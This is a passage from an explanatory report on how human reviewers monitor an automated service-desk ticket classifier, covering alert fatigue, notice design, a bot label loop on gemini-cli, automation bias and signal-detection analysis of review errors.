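Such a detector would help little with very rare errors. If five of the 7,050 tickets are misrouted harassment complaints, a detector for them with the same two error rates would produce about 709 notices, of which only four would be correct. Security teams call this the base-rate problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Axelsson with showing that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare. It cites measurements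 from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Ordinary misroutes are 500 times as common among the desk's automatic decisions as true attacks were among those alerts, so the desk's problem is much milder.

### How people respond to frequent alerts

Alert fatigue means that people respond less and less to notices because most of them need no action. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns clinicians about a prescription or a patient while they work and records what they click.

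Clinicians dismiss most warnings of some kinds. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study of drug-interaction alerts in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre whose system produced 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, and a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the example desk announced every automatic decision, 95% of its notices would concern correct labels, slightly more than the share of alerts judged insignificant at the medical centre.

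A person who overrides an alert may still have paid attention to it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those cases they selected as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some surely did, but others may have picked the quickest way to close the window. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers look at response times, reasons and later safety as well as the override rate. A service desk likewise learns little from the share of notices its staff dismiss, since most of those notices should be dismissed. It needs to know how often a notice about a real error leads to a correction.

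*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing alerts may become a habit that carries over to the alerts that matter. Some evidence links dismissal to the number of alerts. In a study of nurses in UK hospitals, described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. It also compared different nurses at one time, so busier wards might explain some of the difference.

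Quieter notices have the opposite weakness: people don't respond to them. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in neurology clinics at a US medical centre. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt, and 596 encounters were above the trial's cutoff of 2%. In about half of them, the clinician got a pop-up window. In the rest, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician could hover over them to see the same window. Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 42% of the pop-up encounters and 4% of the others.

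The side panel closely resembles a label on a ticket, and the trial suggests that few people will act on a label unless something makes them look at it. Clinicians who got the pop-up chose to screen 121 times but documented an assessment only 63 times, so a response on screen may not mean that the person followed through. The pop-up appeared in fewer than 4% of the clinics' encounters, so the trial doesn't show how clinicians would respond if it appeared every time.

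Other studies make the advantage of interruption look less certain. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that 58 reported better prescribing. Only four tested passive alerts alone. All four reported a benefit, but none was a randomised trial, and randomised trials of alerts of any kind found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than other studies did (50 of 56). One trial of an alert that nearly blocked doctors from prescribing two particular drugs together ended early, because the alert delayed necessary treatment or led doctors to stop the wrong drug. A ticketing system that stops until somebody confirms a label could cause similar but less serious problems.

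Even an alert that works leaves many decisions unchanged. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compared prescribing when the software logged an alert silently with prescribing later, when the alert interrupted the prescriber. Optimal prescribing rose from 7% to 30% of patients. The median prescriber took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. At that pace, the desk would spend nearly 14 hours a month acknowledging 7,050 notices, and seven seconds is hardly enough time to read a ticket and consider where else it might belong.

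Hospital staff in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* disagreed about what makes an alert successful. Administrators thought it had to work as designed and help the hospital follow regulations or respond to safety events, while the clinicians who received it thought it had to change what they did for patients. A desk manager who counts notices sent is using the administrators' definition. The study also argues that an alert should interrupt people only in proportion to how critical it is, which seems to apply to tickets almost unchanged.

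The hospital percentages don't transfer to support tickets. A doctor who gets a warning already knows the case and is making a decision about that patient, whereas a support worker who gets a notice about somebody else's ticket has to read it first. The likely harm is also smaller, so the worker has less reason to bother.

### Ranking the notices

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, do work that is closer to ticket triage because their analysts take alerts from a common list. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The interviewees attributed most false positives to what they called benign triggers, which are correct alarms about events that have a legitimate explanation. An error detector for tickets would have these too. For example, it might flag a ticket classified as Purchase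 because the text mentions passwords repeatedly, when the employee wants to buy a password manager.

One remedy is to rank the alerts and let analysts work down the list until they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this on eight sets of alerts. Their program gave an alert a higher risk score if, for example, its type was rare or several different types had appeared on the same machine within a short time. Combining five such criteria gave an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by the severity level that each detection rule's author had assigned. They also cite a centre that reported its share of true alerts rising from 7% to 33% after it adopted a similar method.

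Moving the desk from all notices to the detector's 950 would be an improvement of about that size, from 5% to 29%. However, Uetz and colleagues measured only how well the program ordered the alerts and did not observe analysts, so the claim that a better order reduces fatigue is still an inference. Their rules also rely on an attack leaving several traces on one machine, whereas a misrouted ticket usually leaves only one. The desk would have to find its own signs of trouble, such as a close runner-up category or a word that rarely appears in the chosen category.

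### How many notices a person can handle

Process plants have long had numerical limits for alarms. The two best-known sources are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of engineering equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable. ISA-18.2 treats two every ten minutes as about the most an operator can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood.

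The detector's 950 notices come to about 45 per working day. If one person receives them all, one arrives every ten or eleven minutes, which is just inside the limit. If that person were notified of every decision, a notice would arrive every 86 seconds. But a plant operator's main job is to watch the process and respond to it, while the desk's staff also have to triage about 140 deferred tickets a day. The plant limits are therefore better treated as a maximum for someone who has no other work.

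Most ticket notices can wait an hour, unlike those in a refinery, and two field experiments suggest that people prefer them to wait. In *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (2015), Kushlev and Dunn had 124 adults check their email three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. Their daily stress was lower in the restricted week. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. People who got their notifications in three daily batches reported better attention and mood than people who got them as usual. Those who got none had few of these benefits and felt more anxious.

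Both experiments relied on self-reports, and neither measured whether people spotted errors. For a desk, a stronger reason to batch notifications is that someone who checks 15 flagged tickets in a row doesn't have to break off from other work 15 times. But with three evenly spaced digests in an eight-hour day, a notice waits 80 minutes on average, and by then a technician may have opened the ticket. A reasonable arrangement is to send immediate messages about the few tickets that can't wait and put the rest in a digest.

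### Reports and suggestions in use

GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a triage program that runs on one of the company's own projects several times a day and whenever somebody files an issue. It uses a small language model, gpt-5-mini, and applies labels without human approval. At the end of each run, it creates or updates a discussion page with a table showing the number, labels, confidence level and model's reasoning for every issue it classified.

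On 29 May 2026, the midday run labelled two issues, both of them reports written by other software. It labelled one automation, because it was an "automated triage report with no bug/feature signal", and the other both documentation and automation. Anyone could review that day's table in a minute. GitHub presents the table as a place where a person can spot and correct a wrong label, but the description doesn't assign anyone to read it.

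GitLab, another company that hosts software projects, gives that job to particular people. According to its *Issue Triage*, it doesn't have enough staff to manually triage issues that lack a group label, so it relies on AI and on the people who file them. Its other checks are triage reports, which *Triage Operations* describes. Each report is a ticket containing a checklist of other tickets that need attention, and software assigns it to named team members. In the report on a group's open work, the product manager handles feature requests and the engineering managers handle bugs, each with a short list of permitted actions, such as setting a severity or closing a duplicate.

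People ignore these reports too, so GitLab automatically closes any report that has been open for more than two weeks. A report is only a checklist, so closing it doesn't settle the tickets on it. Automatic closing keeps old reports from piling up, but it also removes the most visible evidence that nobody did the work.

When GitLab's bot infers which group should own a ticket, it normally also leaves a comment on the ticket explaining the inference. It chooses a group from the ticket's category labels only if more than half of them point to that group, and it leaves unclear cases for manual triage. The ticket's author, an assignee or a team member can then change a label with a one-line command in a comment, for example to add "automation:ml wrong". They can add the security label this way but not remove it, which makes sense if missing a security problem does more harm than a false alarm.

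Bots on other projects also post explanations on the ticket. The triage bot for Dart, Google's programming language, uses a language model to summarise each new issue before assigning an area, and then posts a comment. If the comment includes the summary, the person who filed the issue can check whether it is accurate, which is easier than judging whether a label is right.

These checks all come after the decision, but GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* describes one that comes before it. As a person fills in the form for a new issue, the software looks for matching issues and shows up to three of them in the form. The person can read them or carry on. A wrong suggestion takes only a glance to dismiss, and the software doesn't close any issue because of it. An internal service desk could show its proposed team in the same place. The employee with the broken laptop would see "hardware team"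 before she submitted her request, and could add that part of it was for HR.

### What a notice should contain

These designs and the arithmetic suggest that a useful notice should let its reader confirm a correct label quickly and make wrong labels stand out. Most of the labels a reader checks will be right.

A notification needs to state the decision, in words that describe what will happen next, and the runner-up category. A reader who sees only "Hardware" can easily agree without thinking. Adding the second choice, as in "Hardware, with HR Support second", gives the reader a specific alternative to consider and takes almost no extra space. The confidence score is less useful to the reader than to the software that chose which notices to send, and a high score may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

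The evidence should be a few words from the ticket that the reader can verify. A model's own explanation may be fluent but leave out the sentence that matters. For the laptop ticket, the classifier's best evidence is "replacement laptop" for Hardware and "my supervisor" for the runner-up. The notice should include both quotations, as long as it goes only to people who are allowed to read the complaint. Posting them in a team chat channel or on a public dashboard would spread a confidential report further than the misroute did.

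A notice also needs one named owner, since several recipients can each assume that another will deal with it, and a deadline that falls before the error does its damage. GitLab's software mentions the responsible managers on a serious bug once more than 75% of the time allowed for a fix has passed. However, the allowed time depends on the bug's severity label, and only the top two severity levels trigger the warning. A critical bug mistakenly labelled as third-level therefore triggers no warning. The deadline for checking a priority label has to run from the ticket's arrival and can't depend on the label being checked.

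Finally, the reader should be able to correct the label in one step from the notice. If a correction takes five clicks and a form, a busy person will leave a small error alone. *Automation and triage processes*, the guide to the bots on Google's Gemini CLI software project, gives a good example from a related task. When a bot removes a volunteer from an issue after a week of inactivity, it posts a comment that gives the reason and explains how to reclaim the issue with a single command, "/assign".

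The full notice for the laptop ticket might read "Going to the hardware team at 14:00. Second choice: HR Support. Mentions 'replacement laptop' and 'my supervisor'. Maria to check by 14:00." followed by a button labelled "Move to HR Support".

### A label loop on gemini-cli

Automation can flood the channel it uses to notify people, as the same Google project shows. On 15 January 2026, two scripts on the issue tracker of gemini-cli, a command-line program for using Google's Gemini models, began reversing each other's changes. The best-known case is issue 16728. The person who wrote the scripts explained the cause in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces.

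The first script removed the label "status/need-triage" from an issue under certain conditions. If anyone other than a project maintainer removed a label, the second script put it back and posted a friendly message explaining why. It made no exception for other bots, so it put back the label the first script had removed, and the first script then removed it again.

Their author had submitted both at ten or eleven at night and gone to bed. By morning, affected issues had dozens, hundreds or thousands of these messages, and the page for issue 16728 had another 4,609 collapsed entries. One commenter estimated that ten subscribers would have received 46,000 emails. Another expected GitHub to combine the emails, and nobody in the discussion gave an actual count.

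The messages were fixed text, and the cause was an ordinary fault in two simple rules, although several commenters blamed a language model. Each message met the design standards above by stating what had happened and why. But by the thousandth copy the message was useless, and the repetition would have buried any real comment on the issue.

The maintainer changed the second script to ignore all bots and later added a fuller check of permissions. That fixes this loop, but not one between two other scripts. A commenter recommended a more general safeguard, a counter that stops a script once it has run too many times in a short period. GitLab has a similar limit on its relabelling command, which one requester can use up to 60 times an hour on one ticket. A limit that high would still let through several hundred messages overnight. Few tickets need more than two or three label changes in a day,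 so a service desk could stop its software at the fourth change and send one message to a named person.

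## Why reviewers approve wrong labels

Even when a notice brings the right ticket to the right person, that person may approve the wrong label. Maria might open the notice about the laptop ticket, agree that the employee needs a laptop, and approve the wrong label. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. The share of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how rare errors are and on what the screen shows before she decides.

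### Two ways to get a review wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong label, which is undercorrection, or reject a right one, which is overcorrection. Someone who approves everything never overcorrects, and at the example desk she would be right about 95% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore hardly distinguishes a careful reviewer from one who approves without reading.

Psychologists analyse tasks of this kind with signal detection theory, which replaces accuracy with two measures. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well the reviewer can tell wrong labels from right ones. The criterion, *c*, measures the reviewer's response bias, or how much evidence she wants before she rejects a label. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

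Both measures come from the hit rate *H*, the share of wrong labels she rejects, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of right labels she rejects:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of wrong labels and rejects 16% of right ones has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. Suppose she becomes more reluctant to reject labels, and now catches 50% of wrong ones and rejects 2.3% of right ones. Her *d′* is still 2, because she can tell right labels from wrong ones as well as before, but her *c* has risen to 1, because she wants more evidence before rejecting a label.

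If approving a wrong label and rejecting a right one do equal harm, the reviewer should use the criterion that minimizes total mistakes, *c* = ln(right labels ÷ wrong labels) ÷ *d′*. She should therefore require stronger evidence to reject a label when errors are rarer. The table shows the results for the example desk's 7,050 automatic decisions, of which 350 are wrong, and for the 950 that the previous section's error detector flagged, of which 280 are wrong. The calculation uses a *d′* of 2 and assumes that she corrects every wrong label she catches and that every right label she rejects becomes a misroute.

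| Labels reviewed | Criterion | Wrong labels caught | Right labels changed | Misroutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| All 7,050 | 0 | 290 | 1,060 | 1,120 |
| All 7,050 | 1.5 (best) | 110 | 40 | 280 |
| The 950 flagged | 0.4 (best) | 200 | 50 | 200 |

A reviewer with no bias toward approving or changing labels would catch most of the errors, but she would also change so many correct labels that the desk would end up with three times as many misroutes as it started with. To keep misroutes to a minimum when reviewing the full list, she has to let about 240 wrong labels through. Some undercorrection is therefore a sensible response to rare errors and doesn't indicate carelessness.

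The same reviewer catches nearly twice as many errors with the detector's shorter list, because 29% of its labels are wrong instead of 5%. At the earlier prices, the review would still cost more than it saves. It prevents 150 misroutes, which saves 750 units, but the 950 checks cost 950 units. The earlier break-even point of 190 recognised errors did not account for correct labels that reviewers change to wrong ones. To break even with those included, the reviewer would need a *d′* of about 2.5, and flagged tickets are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

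Accepting a wrong label can do more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does ten times as much harm, the best criterion falls by ln(10) ÷ *d′*, or about 1.15. So a reviewer should need much less evidence to stop a ticket that might contain a harassment complaint than one that might belong to Storage.

### Why people miss rare errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the work they can and leave people to watch for failures. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they also lose the practice they would need to step in. Later experiments on automation complacency, or insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works, found that people missed more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Reviewers are therefore especially likely to miss the mistakes of a classifier that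 is right 95% of the time, week after week.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that research on visual search took up the same problem because airport screeners and radiologists look for important things that are rarely there. A screening programme in North America finds three or four breast cancers per thousand women. Earlier studies of vigilance used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. An X-ray image, like a ticket, stays in view until the viewer moves on, but viewers still miss things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

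Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether the criterion or sensitivity changes when targets become rare. The criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while sensitivity did not change reliably. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, close to the example desk's error rate. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller than 1.8, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

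Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which presumably teaches people to expect nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead included more doubtful cases in a category as clear ones became scarce. Ticket reviewers seldom learn whether a label they approved was wrong, so the shift may be weaker at a service desk than in a laboratory.

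Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted during searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and attribute most misses of rare targets to that drift. The cause matters because shorter sessions might help a reviewer whose mind wanders but would do little for one who has correctly learned that almost every label is right.

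### When the suggestion comes first

A ticket reviewer sees the classifier's label before she has formed a view, whereas someone searching an X-ray image usually starts without an answer. Seeing the label first can lead to automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual distinction between its two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by accepting Hardware for the laptop ticket, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the software didn't point out, such as one of the 70 misroutes that the detector failed to flag.

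People often resist wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated a quantity in pathology images and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their own estimate across a 25% threshold to match the AI's. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong judgement and 38 replaced a correct one. The 38 harmful changes were about 7% of all assessments, but experts gave in to wrong advice at a higher rate than that, because in many of the assessments the advice was right.

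Experience and training may affect how often people follow incorrect advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified aircraft with the help of a decision aid. Members of the general public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

Researchers can tell how much harm a suggested label does only if they know how people would have answered without it. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, a short-text task similar to classifying tickets. GPT-4 supplied labels, and the researchers arranged for 4 in every 20 to be wrong. On the items GPT-4 got wrong, professional tutors were wrong 52% of the time alone and 66% of the time when they saw its label. For people recruited online, the rate rose from 54% to 76%. Most of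 these errors would have happened anyway, because the items a model gets wrong are often hard for people too.

Participants were slightly more accurate overall with the labels, since 16 of every 20 were right. Tutors' accuracy rose from 69.6% without help to an average of 71.6% across the four assisted conditions, and the online recruits' rose from 71.4% to 75.5%. But accepting every label would have given 80% accuracy, so reviewers made the model's output worse on average. The tutors, who had more reason to trust their own judgement, rejected more of the correct labels than the online recruits did.

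### Which errors reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) showed in a study of 2,784 online workers that some wrong answers are easier to spot than others. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table were a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a certain year and category, a statement that an AI had supplied the figure, and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had actually written the suggestions by hand to control the errors.

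The researchers varied three things at random. Some workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it incorrect. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether first impressions last. The researchers also offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. They scored the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

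Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors when catching them required applying the task's rules, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

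Most misclassified tickets resemble the errors that reviewers needed rules to catch. "Hardware" is spelled correctly and matches most of the words in the laptop ticket. To reject it, Maria has to remember that a complaint about a supervisor goes to HR whatever else the ticket asks for. She should know her desk's rules better than an online worker knows emissions accounting, so the 31% figure doesn't predict how she will do, but the same kinds of errors are probably harder for her to catch.

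Workers who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. Beck and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as an example of automation bias. In the full results, however, these workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Accuracy did not differ in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent.

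In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised reviewers' criterion for changing a label but left their sensitivity, or ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, about the same. Whether that is harmful depends on how many labels are wrong. More than half of the scored suggestions in the experiment were wrong, but 19 of every 20 labels at the example desk are right. A form that discourages needless changes could therefore reduce misroutes overall at that desk, even though more of the classifier's errors would go unnoticed.

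Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. But among the 1,230 workers who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the result. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment also cannot show how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

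### When there is no agreed right answer

Every emissions table had one correct value, but experienced staff might disagree about whether a request for an administrator's laptop belongs under Hardware or Administrative rights. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a task that also leaves much room for disagreement. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about COVID-19 and vaccination, with themes such as mistrust or getting back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

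People's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they worked alone and by 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions first, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The overlap rose even in the version that identified the suggestions as AI-generated. On a stricter measure, which required all five people to agree with the model, the overlap rose from 8% to as much as 38% when the suggested labels were already highlighted in the form. A ticketing system that fills in the category field for a person to save uses much the same design.

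People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds when working alone. The assisted groups had to answer an additional question about the quality of the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Those groups also reported more confidence in their answers.

The suggestions made the model look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of right labels that it found; a perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own answers were the same. A service desk that measures its classifier by how often staff leave the label unchanged will get a similarly inflated figure, and if it retrains the classifier on those labels,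 it will pass on the influence of the suggestions.

The counts for individual themes changed too. The theme "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 excerpts in the unassisted labels and 19 in the labels made with GPT-4's text suggestions. A similar shift in ticket category counts could mislead a manager who uses them to plan staffing.

None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse, because the task was subjective, people working alone agreed with one another only a little or moderately, and there was no independent answer to check the labels against. The annotators were also crowdworkers with no stake in the categories, so a technician who has handled storage requests for years may be harder to sway.

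### Deciding before seeing the label

The most direct remedy is to hide the classifier's label until the reviewer has chosen her own. *Trusting the Tool* counts this among the "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice, and cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that had annotators label the text themselves, then compared their labels with a language model's. The model had identified some cases that people overlooked, such as an Italian sentence about food that "doesn't look vegetarian", which belonged under the vegetarian label. Reviewers can therefore still benefit from the classifier's label when they see it after choosing their own.

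People can be misled by an AI's suggestion even when they decide on their own answer first. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's, and they still abandoned more sound judgements than mistaken ones. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. This held after the analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so confidence seems to make people keep wrong first answers as well as right ones.

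The other drawback is that labeling a ticket from scratch amounts to triaging it, so the desk would lose all the labor saved by automation if people did this for all 7,050 decisions. It makes more sense for the 2,950 tickets that a person triages anyway, and for audit samples, where the desk wants an independent answer.

### Showing alternatives and explanations

The notice proposed for the laptop ticket names a runner-up category because a specific alternative is meant to make people think. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested a similar aid in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). For questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, marginally above the model's 37.7%. But the gain came mostly from questions the model had answered correctly,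 where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it had answered incorrectly, they improved by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A runner-up is a good aid for someone triaging deferred tickets, but there is little evidence that it helps people catch errors.

When a system suggests several labels, reviewers may do better if they have to choose one of them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a large experiment in which people did worse when they could choose an answer outside the list. They rejected lists that contained the right answer more often than they found the right answer outside lists that lacked it. This supports the short list at Wilk's company, at least for typical tickets. But reviewers may need a free choice of labels for unusual tickets. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image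 Labeling* (2024) reports that when images were hard and unlike the model's training data, people with only their own judgement and a label search tool were sometimes more likely to be right than people with a list.

Explaining a label to reviewers can make them more likely to approve it, even when it is wrong. In some rounds of their experiment, Chen and colleagues showed participants GPT-4's written reasons along with its label. The reasons made people accept more wrong labels and did not significantly improve accuracy. Tutors also took about 10 seconds per item instead of 6. Highlighting the relevant words in the text did not significantly increase over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either and took about as long. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of text labelling, found that people who saw a model's explanations agreed with its labels more.

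Explanations do reduce over-reliance in some tasks, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that this happens only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. An explanation that points to one clause in a long contract can save a lot of work, but a reviewer can read a typical ticket in the time it takes to read a paragraph about it. The short ticket quotations in the proposed notice are closer to highlighting. On this evidence they are unlikely to do harm, but a desk shouldn't count on them to reveal errors.

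### Making corrections easier and reviewers slower

Because the extra effort of correcting a suggestion can discourage reviewers from doing so, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are correct and another supply the right values. At a service desk, reviewers could accept or reject a label with one click, and tickets with rejected labels could go to the ordinary triage queue.

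The results suggest that making approval and correction take equal effort would increase corrections of all kinds, including needless ones, and leave accuracy roughly unchanged. The triage queue would catch many of the needless corrections, but each would require an extra check. Equal effort is most useful where a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check, as with possible HR complaints.

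Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Forcing people to wait before answering, splitting each display into halves, and showing people which parts they hadn't looked at did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets. Filming people improved detection in general, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

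Researchers did remove the disadvantage by asking people to point to the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. A desk could try this by showing reviewers 20 tickets and asking which is most likely to be in the wrong queue. At a 5% error rate, though, more than a third of these batches would contain no error, so somebody would have to check the chosen ticket. When researchers added that second step as a yes-or-no question, the disadvantage came back.

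### Planting known errors

Airports insert images of guns and explosives into the X-rays of real bags and tell screeners immediately when they spot one. Ticket systems could do the same by mixing in tickets whose labels are known to be wrong. Reviewers would see errors more often and, in theory, need less evidence to reject a label.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays had a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that always had one, and pointed it out after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a further experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, but when all the planted targets were Ts, they became no better at finding Os. A desk that plants misfiled printer requests should therefore not expect its reviewers to notice more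 hidden complaints.

In other tests, planted targets also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe used simplified laboratory images to compare planting targets with Australia's practice of having two people read each mammogram. Planting raised the apparent share of targets from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also reported more that weren't there. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not clearly improve, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

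*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to everyday labelling work. On a commercial platform, 290 people sorted images of white blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. They also sorted images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and received feedback on those. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of them did, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

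The example desk would have to add about 19 planted tickets for every 100 real ones to raise the error rate in the full stream from 5% to 20%, and it would have to pay for a check on each. The detector's list already has an error rate above 20%, so improving the detector is probably a better use of the money.

### Adding or rotating reviewers

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how the desk combines the two opinions. In an earlier laboratory study that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the average person missed 51% of those. Majority votes among seven people missed more. If each person catches an error with probability *p*, a majority of three catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

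The reviewer in the table above, working through the full list, catches about 31% of the wrong labels. A majority of three such reviewers would catch about 23%. If the desk acted whenever any of the three objected, it would catch about 67%, but this would take three times the labour of a single reviewer and change about three times as many right labels. Both figures depend on the reviewers missing errors independently of one another. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one of two searchers misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, and Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether a second reader helps with rare targets.

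Epping and colleagues got better results by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. They adjusted each person's estimate using that person's record on images with known answers, averaged the estimates of nine people, and then corrected the average in the same way. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, the corrected averages missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and gave false alarms on about 3% of the others. Getting nine opinions per ticket is impractical for routine routing, but a desk could ask one reviewer how likely the label is to be wrong and send the doubtful tickets to a colleague.

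Rotating reviewers is often recommended for monotonous work, but there seem to be no direct tests of it in label review. If Dewis and colleagues are right about mind wandering, a fresh reviewer should catch more errors. But if the criterion is the main cause, the new reviewer will soon learn that nearly every label is right and behave the same way. Rotation might still help because reviewers differ in how much they trust AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions, so a desk whose only reviewer strongly trusts the classifier could benefit from rotating in a colleague.

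## What happens when a misclassification goes unnoticed

Reviewers miss some wrong labels, and nobody reviews most of the others. At the example desk, about 350 tickets a month go to the wrong queue at a threshold of 0.60, and more reach the right queue with a wrong priority or category. The consequences depend largely on which field is wrong. A ticket sent to the wrong team soon reaches somebody who can recognise the mistake, but one with a priority set too low, a wrong category or a catch-all label can look normal to everyone who handles it.

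### The wrong team

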